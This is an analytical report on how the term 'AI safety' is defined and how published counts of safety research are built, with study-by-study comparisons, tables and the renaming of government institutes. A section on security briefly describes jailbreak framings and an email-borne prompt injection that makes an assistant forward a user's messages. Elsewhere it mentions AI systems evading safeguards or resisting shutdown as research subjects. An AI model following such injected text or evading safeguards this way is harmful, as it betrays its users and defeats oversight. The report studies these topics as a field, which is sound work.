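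They suggest several reasons for this order of priorities, though they acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception. The law already covers discrimination and some harmful content. Customers want a product they are comfortable using. Toxic text is easy to recognize, and researchers had already built data sets and tests for it. University researchers have less money and computing power, and tend to follow the companies. The commercial reasons seem strong. For example, a bank will not want the chatbot on its website to insult customers, regardless of what its managers think about the risk of human extinction.

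Even this wide use of "safety" leaves out some harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that companies pay little attention to addiction and to the loss of skills in people who rely on AI too much. A user's dependence on a chatbot may develop over months of polite conversation, so a moderator may not be able to detect it from a single message, as they could an insult.

Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity classifiers, the removal of toxic language and alignment training can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter might, for example, mistake a friendly message in that dialect for abuse. The researchers presented these papers as ethics, so a company can describe a filter as safety work while research on the people it silences is labeled ethics.

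Researchers who classify the harms of language models also added loss of control late. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe an influential taxonomy with six areas of risk, which include hate speech, misinformation, malicious use and environmental damage. A later version added a seventh area for risks such as loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Someone who learned the subject from the earlier taxonomy could reasonably think that safety began with content moderation and was later extended to catastrophic risks.

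*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, goes further and calls much current research too broad because it covers existential risk, the boundaries of AI ethics and government policy. Chua, Li and colleagues, who searched 13 computer science conferences for papers on AI safety and language models, consider these topics important but not directly about how the models function. Their own list of safety problems includes toxicity, bias, leaks of private data, copyright infringement and false statements.

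The older concern still appears in their section on "safety at scale", which covers how people might supervise models that surpass them. But the same section covers "catastrophic forgetting". This standard term means that a model loses old skills while learning new ones, and it doesn't refer to catastrophes.

### How companies write about safety

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, traced OpenAI's vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of its website and compared them with its research publications. They then counted 75 concepts year by year, grouping variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" together. These are some of their counts for the web articles:

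| Concept | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 27 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Mentions of safety in OpenAI's articles rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024. These are raw totals, and OpenAI may have published much more text after it released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. But more text should also have raised mentions of "alignment", which fell from 57 to 40. In 2022 OpenAI mentioned safety and alignment about equally often, and two years later it mentioned safety 17 times as often as alignment. OpenAI had also changed which words it preferred, because more text alone can't explain that shift.

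The words used with "safety" also changed. In the early years, the few phrases containing "safety" included "concrete safety problem". The peak in 2019 coincides with OpenAI's release of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing learning systems, so a single product name may account for much of it. From 2020 to 2022, Wilfley and colleagues found phrases such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident". In 2023 and 2024, the word appeared alongside risk, governance and the names of committees, and by mid-2025 it appeared in phrases such as "safety testing".

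One study used a program to group common phrases from OpenAI's web articles and research publications by similar meaning, then labeled the groups by hand. In the web articles, the groups for safety engineering, security, governance and transparency overlapped. In the research publications, the subjects were more distinct, and one group was about harm and content safety. OpenAI seems to use "safety" as a general heading when addressing the public and to be more specific when addressing researchers.

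The study also shows that word counts can hide changes in meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of the rule by which a learning system chooses its actions. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI used it more often for governance and for rules about using its products. Tags can change too. OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment", but it now appears only under "Safety".

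Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and they accuse it of ethics washing, or using the language of ethics for the sake of reputation. Only 16 of the 424 web articles used a form of the word "ethics", compared with 31 of the 180 publications they reviewed. These figures support the claim about vocabulary but can't establish the accusation, because a company could work hard on discrimination and call the work safety. The researchers call for studies that compare such statements with technical practice.

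De and colleagues read fewer documents more closely. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for pages containing at least one of seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "transparency". By July 2025 they had collected 75 documents, about half of which were company policy updates and similar announcements. Two of the three researchers developed a set of codes together, and one of them then applied it to every document.

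The companies wrote about a very wide range of risks, including toxicity and bias, false information, terrorists building biological weapons, and AI systems that knowingly get around their safeguards. They spread responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. They compared their testing to the monitoring of nuclear plants and the flight testing of aircraft. Anthropic asked for regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google warned that the wrong liability rules could stifle innovation or even reduce safety.

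De and colleagues argue that such documents make companies look like the natural authorities on what safety means. The documents give this interpretation some support, since a company that defines the risks, designs the tests and reports the results has considerable influence over what the word means. The range of subjects covered is limited evidence of how companies use the word, because De and colleagues deliberately adopted a broad idea of safety and included pages that never mention it by name. Their study shows that companies discuss bias and bioweapons in the same kinds of documents, but it can't show how often companies call both "safety".

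### How security became safety

De and colleagues quote earlier researchers who distinguish security from safety. Security is protection from deliberate threats, such as an attacker, while safety is protection from situations likely to cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A chatbot can encourage a depressed user to stop eating without anyone attacking it, whereas a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing a virus is attacking it.

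Chatbots blurred this distinction because their safety measures gave attackers something to defeat. When a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, people look for ways around the refusals, called jailbreaks. They may ask for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a play, or pretend to be a doctor. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. An email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the user's other messages to a stranger, and the assistant may follow it because it can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the text it is processing.

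This work is familiar to security researchers, who look for a weakness, report it, watch the company repair it and look for another. Researchers who studied altered pictures, like those in the bicycle example, were already doing similar work under the name "robustness". Both groups could keep their methods, but because the companies had named their refusals "safety", a way to break the refusals now counted as a safety failure and a way to protect them counted as a safety method.

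Research papers and company documents both combine the vocabulary of safety and security. Chua and colleagues use the category "prompt safety" for jailbreak and prompt injection attacks and the guardrails that defend against them. The phrase "safety bounty" in OpenAI's articles recalls the bug bounties that software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. OpenAI's board oversees such matters through its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic describes its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that guard a model against "universal jailbreaks", as a defense against misuse. It also monitors how people use its models to find coordinated misuse that can't be detected in a single conversation.

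Research on jailbreaks can bear directly on catastrophic risk. If a model knows how to make a biological weapon, its refusal to explain does little good when people can easily get around it. But a defense that protects this refusal also protects a refusal to write pornography, and a jailbreak paper's title rarely shows which refusal the researchers had in mind.

### Two governments drop the word

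The UK government used a very wide definition at first. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 document in which the government's AI Safety Institute listed psychological effects, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties of a system that matter for safety. The discussion paper for the 2023 international AI Safety Summit had divided the subject into misuse, loss of control and societal harms, which included bias and disruption of the labor market. After the summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the final declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

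In February 2025, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that his department would deal with those through other programs. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

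The institute's officials and critics disagreed about how much had changed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that had asked the government in 2023 for an expansive definition of AI safety, told the newspaper that he was deeply concerned. The institute's own 2024 list of topics shows that bias had been within its remit. Hogarth and Kyle could still be right about the work itself if the staff had spent little time on bias.

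The change only partly returned the institute's focus to catastrophic risk. Kyle's letter still allows that danger may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release on the new name, also announced a team for criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. Criminal misuse includes harms such as fraud, which ruins lives but does not threaten humanity. Child sexual abuse material, one of the gravest subjects in content moderation, also stayed within the institute's remit as a crime.

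On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would remain part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. NIST (2025) described it as the main point of contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems or do research on them with the government.

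Lutnick wanted CAISI's evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI would also look into foreign influence through rival countries' AI. Rather than setting aside topics by name, as Kyle had done with two, Lutnick accused officials of using "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He promised, in remarks quoted by MeriTalk, that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is less clear whether CAISI would evaluate loss of control, because that depends on what officials are willing to call demonstrable.

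By then, its association with content moderation had made the word "safety" a political liability. Krueger says the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He thinks this was easy because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. He says the conflation led some people to rename their work "AI security".

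If many researchers also start calling their safety work "security", counts of safety research will be too low, whereas critics of inflated figures worry that they are too high. Suppose a team tests every year whether new models can help someone make a nerve agent, and in 2025 it starts calling this work security instead of safety. A keyword search for "safety" will miss the work from then on, even though the team is still doing it.

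### Narrow company frameworks and wide conference topics

Most leading AI companies have published a policy on severe risks, usually called a frontier safety framework or a responsible scaling policy. In it, the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to certain steps if a model acquires them. For example, it might promise to test whether a model can substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards before release if it can.

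Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks, whatever their names, concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. If a company found that its model treated Black applicants worse in housing or job decisions, its framework would usually not require it to do anything. They mention two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

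One can defend the omission on the grounds that a threshold suits an ability that weak models lack and stronger ones may suddenly gain. Even weak models discriminate, so waiting for a warning sign makes little sense. Outside these frameworks, the same companies have discussed discrimination and hate speech in their technical documents since 2022, as Chalkidis and Søgaard found. An employee at one of them can use "safety" in the wide sense when describing a chatbot's refusals and in the narrow sense when asking whether the company may release a model.

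NVIDIA's framework shows, however, that a company can write a rule for discrimination if it wants one. Silva and Oduro's deeper objection is that the frameworks influence which tests people build and, through those tests, which research gets funded and published. This seems likely, though their study measures published papers, not how funders or companies decide.

The wide sense of "safety" is still used outside the company frameworks. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers a wider range of risks than those frameworks do, sorting them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Conference organizers use even broader categories. ICLR's single topic for fairness, safety and privacy could include a study of racial bias in lending, a method that keeps a model from revealing medical records or a test of whether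 an AI agent will resist being switched off. If the number of papers under that topic tripled, the total would not show which of these subjects had grown.

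## What do the published counts of safety research measure?

ETO estimates that AI safety makes up about 2% of all AI research. Silva and Oduro define safety much more narrowly, yet put its share at 6.4% of the papers at ten conferences in 2025. Both figures can be right, because the two groups searched different collections of papers from different years.

### ETO's broad count

ETO draws on a merged collection that now holds more than 280 million scholarly articles from every field. Its count of safety research includes only articles with an English title or abstract. One classifier identifies AI research in any field, and another identifies which of those AI articles concern safety.

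In an earlier brief, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a narrower approach. It called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and looked for just three kinds of technical work: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability researchers try to learn what the numbers inside a model do. In reward learning, a model learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one.

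ETO includes all of this, along with research on unwanted bias, monitoring AI systems, testing them in real use, and training their users. A study of how to teach nurses when to overrule a diagnostic program could count. ETO leaves out philosophical arguments about what fairness means, most research on protecting privacy in machine learning, and the use of AI to make something else safer, such as software that detects intruders on a network. Policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem are "less likely" to qualify. If an article's subject is unclear, ETO's rule is to leave it out.

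ETO's count would probably exclude a proposal for a treaty on superhuman AI as policy research, and it might even exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a research agenda. For someone who wants to know about catastrophic risk, the count includes far too many papers but also leaves out some relevant ones, so subtracting the papers on bias and explainability would not give the right number.

ETO built its safety classifier with weak supervision. Staff had labeled 2,806 articles, a small number for training a classifier, so ETO also used rules of thumb that could each vote on an article's label. For example, a rule might mark any abstract that contains the phrase "adversarial example" as safety research. ETO kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time on a test sample and used them to provisionally label thousands more articles. It then trained the final classifier on these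 labels, which it calls "weak" because many of them are wrong.

ETO checked the result against articles that staff had labeled. Of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research, 73% really were (its precision), and it found 80% of the articles that staff considered safety research (its recall). These errors partly cancel out in the total. If the same rates held for a count of 45,000 articles, about 33,000 would be genuine and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 others, so the true total would be about 41,000.

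These rates may not hold for the whole collection, however, because safety research is rare there and ETO took some of the labeled articles from conferences and workshops where it is common. If the classifier marked 2% of all AI articles as safety research, and wrongly marked one in every 200 ordinary AI articles, about a quarter of the marked articles would be mistakes. CSET has released the classifier's labels for articles in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, so other researchers can check them.

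ETO's counts could overstate or understate growth. Some of its rules use the year of publication, and if any of them treat a recent date as a sign of safety research, the method produces part of the measured growth. ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, which would make growth look too small.

The first edition of the count, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and growth of 315% over that period. The next edition found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%. By either count, the yearly number of articles rose a little more than fourfold in five years.

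### Why the American figures fell

The share of safety articles with an author at an American organization was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second, and 21% in ETO's current table, which covers 2019 to 2024. A reader comparing these figures might conclude that the United States was rapidly losing interest in AI safety.

The second edition's figures work out to about 13,500 American articles, but the current table's total is 11,829. The current table drops 2018 and adds 2024. Yearly American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, according to the table, so the change of years should have raised the total. The missing articles had already been published, so the data must have changed.

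ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7% of the publications in its data as a result. ETO also built a new program to match authors with organizations and countries, and warned that some publication counts had fallen because the program corrected earlier mistakes.

The loss of Web of Science can't explain the whole fall. Taking 7% off 13,500 leaves about 12,500, which is still more than the current figure, even before adding the extra year of growth. ETO also found that the loss was fairly even across regions, which would not change the American share. The new matching program is therefore a likely cause, though ETO has not said how much it affected the safety figures. Some of the fall in the American share may be real, because other countries' output grew faster. Since 2019, China's has risen 365% and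 India's 1,481%.

None of this explains the earlier drop from 40% to 30%, which came before the new program. ETO includes articles with no recorded affiliation in its world total but doesn't count them toward any country, so gaps in the records could lower a country's share. But the Chinese share stayed at 12% and the European share fell only from 19% to 18%, so gaps could explain the drop only if they were mainly in the records of American articles. Comparing years within one edition is safer than comparing different editions.

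### Keywords, then a language model

The other major counts cover conference papers. Roytburg and Miller counted papers to find out how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences and related publications had put out since 2020, including workshop papers and demonstrations. Their data for 2025 leave out NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

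Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists are broad. The safety list includes specialist terms such as "corrigibility", which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but also "testing" and "validation", which can appear in almost any technical paper. They tested the lists on 225 papers that they had labeled by hand. The safety list caught 91% of the safety papers, but its false-positive rate was 41%. The 91% may overstate how well the list finds safety papers, because the safety papers in this test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

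The lists left 11,831 papers. Roytburg and Miller gave the titles and abstracts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and asked whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. They defined safety as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and true to their intended behavior. Their example of a paper to keep was one presenting a method for making language models produce less harmful content. They told the model to exclude papers on protection against ordinary cyberattacks, as well as surveys and datasets that add nothing new to either field.

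The model kept 6,442 papers. Two people judged a sample of 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with the model 91% of the time and the other 94%. This agreement strongly supports the second step, but it doesn't show how many safety papers the keywords missed, because every paper in the sample had already matched a keyword.

Roytburg and Miller used keywords again to divide the 6,442 papers between the two fields. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as "pure" safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as "pure" ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. An author's choice of words can therefore move a paper from one group to another. A pure safety paper on jailbreaks becomes mixed if its author adds that the attack spreads "disinformation", which is on the ethics list.

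### Two counts of frontier safety

A tracker published in 2026 covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers used a DeepSeek language model to sort all 55,794 papers these conferences accepted from 2019 on into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class is for frontier AI and misalignment, while general reliability and fairness have their own classes.

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and the number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold. The 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. This probably has little effect on the share, since the three conferences have similar shares, but the growth in the number of papers will be larger once NeurIPS is included.

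The hundredfold rise tells us little because it starts from such a small number, though nobody disputes that there were few safety papers in 2019. The tracker found 9 that year and 999 in 2026, an increase of 111 times. If the model missed just three papers in 2019, the true increase would be 83 times. The makers publish the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual decisions, but they don't report how often the model and human readers agree.

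Silva and Oduro studied the same three conferences, four more on AI and language processing, and three on ethics and society. They included only main-track papers, not those from workshops or the datasets and benchmarks tracks. That may exclude a fair amount of safety work, because researchers often publish tests of dangerous behavior as benchmarks.

Silva and Oduro's corpus has 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They sorted the papers in two stages, using a different DeepSeek model for each. The first model placed each paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because they could remove a wrongly included paper later but could not recover a lost one. This left 3,172 possible safety papers.

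In the second stage, a model with longer instructions judged how central safety was to each of those papers. It could be a side note, a goal equal to others or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was a side note and kept 2,182. The number rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, then jumped to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The number of papers at these conferences almost tripled over the same years, so the rise breaks down as follows:

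38-fold growth in safety papers ≈ 2.9-fold growth in all papers × 13-fold growth in safety's share

Silva and Oduro's results look much like the tracker's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two projects used nearly the same four classes, models from the same company and many of the same papers. A systematic fault in the definition or the models would probably affect both sets of results.

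### How much depends on the second stage

To test their method, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of papers. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note.

An agreement of 85% can be less impressive than it sounds. Both models let most papers through, so they would often have agreed even if they had guessed. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

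kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Here kappa is 0.46, which is only moderate by the usual convention. Given the observed agreement of 85%, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of the papers, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46. With samples of this size, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.61.

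Silva and Oduro point out that kappa drops when one answer is far more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, gives 0.79. One of the two researchers also read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this question and sided with the main model on 29. That is reassuring, but it is one person's judgment, made with the same definitions the models used, and it can't reveal papers that both models got wrong. The sample also mixes safety papers with ethics papers, so the kappa for safety alone could be higher or lower.

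The growth multiple depends heavily on the second stage. Silva and Oduro report that in every year, the share of papers that passed the second stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share that passed the first. They conclude that the upward trend does not come from the generous first stage, and the share does rise by about six percentage points at both stages. But the reported gap would put safety's share after the first stage at roughly 2% in 2020 and 8% in 2025, which is a fourfold rise, compared with a thirteenfold rise after the second stage.

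It would also mean that only about a quarter of the possible safety papers from 2020 passed the second stage, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that safety research became more committed as it grew, and they may be right. But the share would also rise if authors simply made safety more prominent in their abstracts, because the models use only the abstracts.

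### What AI companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure the companies' own work. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from the publications index of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. He then had a Gemini model estimate, from each item's title alone, how likely it was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if the model's probability for safety was high enough.

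Finke found that safety research was a falling share of Anthropic's output, a rising share of OpenAI's and a slightly rising share of Google DeepMind's. The fall at Anthropic surprised him because people in his circle consider Anthropic the company that does most for safety. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched. Finke agreed and said he would probably need to produce a second version.

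The companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret but are often willing to publish safety research, a problem that more searching can't fix. If a company completed 10 safety projects and 90 projects on better models, and published all the safety projects but only 10 of the others, half of its published research would be about safety, compared with 10% of all its research. Google DeepMind's share is distorted in a different way, because the company also publishes a lot of research in other sciences. Finke describes his measurement as accurate but doubts how closely it reflects what he wanted to know.

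### Why a narrower definition can give a larger share

Silva and Oduro report a larger share of safety research than ETO, even though they count fewer kinds of research. This is partly because their 6.4% is for 2025 alone, while ETO's 2% covers six years. Over all six years in Silva and Oduro's data, safety's share was 3.1%, which removes most of the gap.

The rest can come from the total number of AI papers used to calculate each share. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's collection must contain about 2.25 million AI articles for those years. These can include articles unlikely to appear at ICLR, such as one on using image recognition to find diseased tomato plants. ETO found about 20 times as many safety papers as Silva and Oduro did, but compared them with more than 30 times as many AI papers. Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers would be about 0.1% of ETO's 2.25 million.

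That 0.1% is not a good estimate of frontier safety's share of all AI research, because it leaves out everything published outside the ten conferences. Silva and Oduro's own figure instead measures how much safety's presence has grown at a set of prominent conferences.

### What the 2% figure can support

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) brought the 2% figure to a wide audience. The news site, which had received the first edition of ETO's count exclusively, used the figure to suggest that there was more talk about AI safety than research on it. It also reported that safety made up 5% of 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, but only 1% of Chinese papers. It noted that ETO had chosen a broad definition, which people can easily leave out when they repeat the figure, and that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy,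 a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety.

The figure supports the claim that safety is a small part of published AI research in English, even when safety includes bias and explainability. The classifier's errors are unlikely to change this, because the true share would be only about 4% even if ETO had missed half of all safety articles.

The share of AI research about catastrophic risk is probably far lower than ETO's 2%, since ETO includes so much else, but it also leaves out some work, so 2% is not a strict upper limit. The figure counts articles rather than money or effort, so an article that applies a standard program to tomato plants counts as much as one that took ten people a year. As Semafor noted, companies also do safety work that they never publish.

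The figure is also a poor guide to the trend. ETO reported about 2% in both editions, but safety research could still have grown faster than AI research, since a rise in its share from 1.6% to 2.4% would round to 2% both times. Averaging over six years can hide an even larger change. If AI research had doubled between 2018 and 2023 while safety research grew fourfold, both at a steady rate, safety's share could have gone from about 1.3% to 2.6% and still averaged 2%.

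People can accept the 2% figure and still disagree about whether it is too little. Semafor's reporter thought 30,000 papers was a lot for such a young technology. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival might think it was far too few, especially after learning how many of the papers were about other things.

### The counts side by side

| Count | Papers | Meaning of safety | Method of sorting | Main result |
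|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | Broad, including bias and explainability | Classifier trained with rules and labels from staff | About 30,000 safety articles, or 2%; growth of 315% |
| ETO, second edition | The same kind of articles, 2018–2023 | The same | The same | About 45,000 safety articles, or 2%; growth of 312% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve venues, 2020 to part of 2025 | Technical work to make advanced AI robust, reliable and true to its intended behavior | Keywords, then a language model | 6,442 safety and ethics papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms |
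| Tracker of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 55,794 papers, 2019 to part of 2026 | Frontier | Language model reading titles and abstracts | 2,328 safety papers; share up from 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Frontier | Language models in two stages, reading titles and abstracts | 2,182 safety papers; share up from 0.5% to 6.4% |
| Finke | 378 posts and papers from three AI companies, up to 2025 | One of three topics the model could choose | Language model reading titles only | Safety's share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind |

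## What kinds of papers are inside the counts?

Roytburg and Miller collected papers from nine of the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, so many papers went through both sorting processes. To compare how the two processes sorted the same papers, Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, conference and year. They found matches for 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that the wider count had kept from those conferences. The unmatched fifth probably includes workshop papers and demonstrations, which only Roytburg and Miller collected.

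### The same papers under two definitions

The rows of this table give the categories from the wider count. The columns show where the same papers ended up after the first stage of the frontier count.

| Category in the wider count | Papers | Frontier safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
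| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, only about 514 are safety papers under the frontier definition. That is a high estimate because it comes from the first stage of classification, which was meant to let doubtful papers through. In the whole study, 69% of the papers that the first stage classed as safety also passed the second. If no more than 69% of the 514 passed, fewer than one in five of the 1,882 would still count as safety papers.

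Silva and Oduro's checks suggest that their model was too lenient rather than too strict. One of the researchers read 30 papers on which the main model and a second model disagreed about whether to keep the paper as safety or ethics, and thought the main model was wrong about 18 of them. In all 18 cases, it had kept a paper it should have dropped, such as one about "bias" in the statistical sense.

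About 583 of the 1,882 papers were in the reliability class. According to Silva and Oduro, the wider count follows the "ML safety" agenda of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Roytburg and Miller's keywords include "out-of-distribution", which describes data unlike the data a model learned from. For example, a program trained on one hospital's X-rays might make more mistakes on X-rays from another hospital's machine. Another keyword is "formal verification", which can mean proving mathematically that no small change to a picture of a stop sign will change a program's answer. Silva and Oduro treat such work on narrow systems as reliability so that general improvements in reliability don't count as progress on safety.

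An even larger group, about 604 papers, was classified as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn a reward. A conservative method usually gives low scores to actions it has little data about. If a warehouse robot learns from recordings in which no robot took a corner at full speed, the method will give that action a low score. This keeps the program from overestimating actions missing from its data, which is useful even if it only plays video games.

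"Safe" reinforcement learning causes similar confusion. In this work, a program has to earn reward while keeping some cost, such as the number of collisions in a simulation, below a limit. An abstract may therefore describe satisfying "safety constraints" without mentioning misuse, catastrophe or highly capable AI. Including some of this work in the wider count is still reasonable, because Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys organized around the five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of those problems was how to keep a cleaning robot from trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and a paper on preventing this belongs to that agenda even if the robot isn't a frontier system. Some of the 604 papers may have been included in the wider count by mistake, but others are safety papers under the 2016 agenda.

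The last 181 or so papers were classed as ethics. Roytburg and Miller's model example of a safety paper presents a way to make language models produce less harmful content. If that content is racial stereotypes, Silva and Oduro would usually class the paper as ethics, unless it mainly treats the stereotypes as a problem of frontier models, for instance in a study of guardrails. They also split privacy research, classing a method for training a model without exposing patients' records as ethics and an attack that extracts private data from a large language model as safety.

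Explainability papers fall into all four classes. A paper on highlighting the part of an X-ray that a program relied on would probably count as reliability, and one on explaining to applicants why a program rejected their loan applications would count as ethics. A study of how language models represent facts would count as safety. Roytburg and Miller merge explainability with safety, so a change in any of these kinds of research could affect their safety count.

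The two studies agree much more on ethics, at 81%, because their definitions are similar and both include bias, accountability and privacy. This doesn't mean that "ethics" is a clearer word than "safety". Results also differ by conference. Silva and Oduro put more than 95% of the matched papers from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and society, in either ethics or safety, compared with 37% of those from NeurIPS. A conference devoted to fairness accepts few ordinary machine-learning papers that a classifier could mistake for ethics or safety papers.

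Silva and Oduro suggest adding their reliability class to safety for readers who prefer a broader definition. This recovers only 58% of the papers in the first row of the table, so readers can't convert one count into the other by adding that class.

A definition based on motive would be stricter still. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. One of its compilers called the papers by Hendrycks, whose agenda is behind the wide count, "very borderline" and said they would probably be left out if the compiler were classifying them again. The compiler thought the work was good but expected it would have happened even if nobody had been motivated by the safety of transformative AI.

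### What the frontier counts contain

The frontier definition removes most work on narrow systems, but the remaining papers still cover many subjects. Silva and Oduro gave each safety paper a main subject, as did *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which tracks three large conferences.

| Main subject | What researchers do | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019 to part of 2026 |
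|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside a model | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model resist hostile input | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
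| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise models whose work is hard to check | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful, biased or untrustworthy output | 91 (4.2%) | No such category |
| Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | Study hidden hostile behavior, severe misuse and ways to contain them | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |
| Everything else | Includes monitoring, policy and theory | 118 (5.4%) | 166 (7.1%) |

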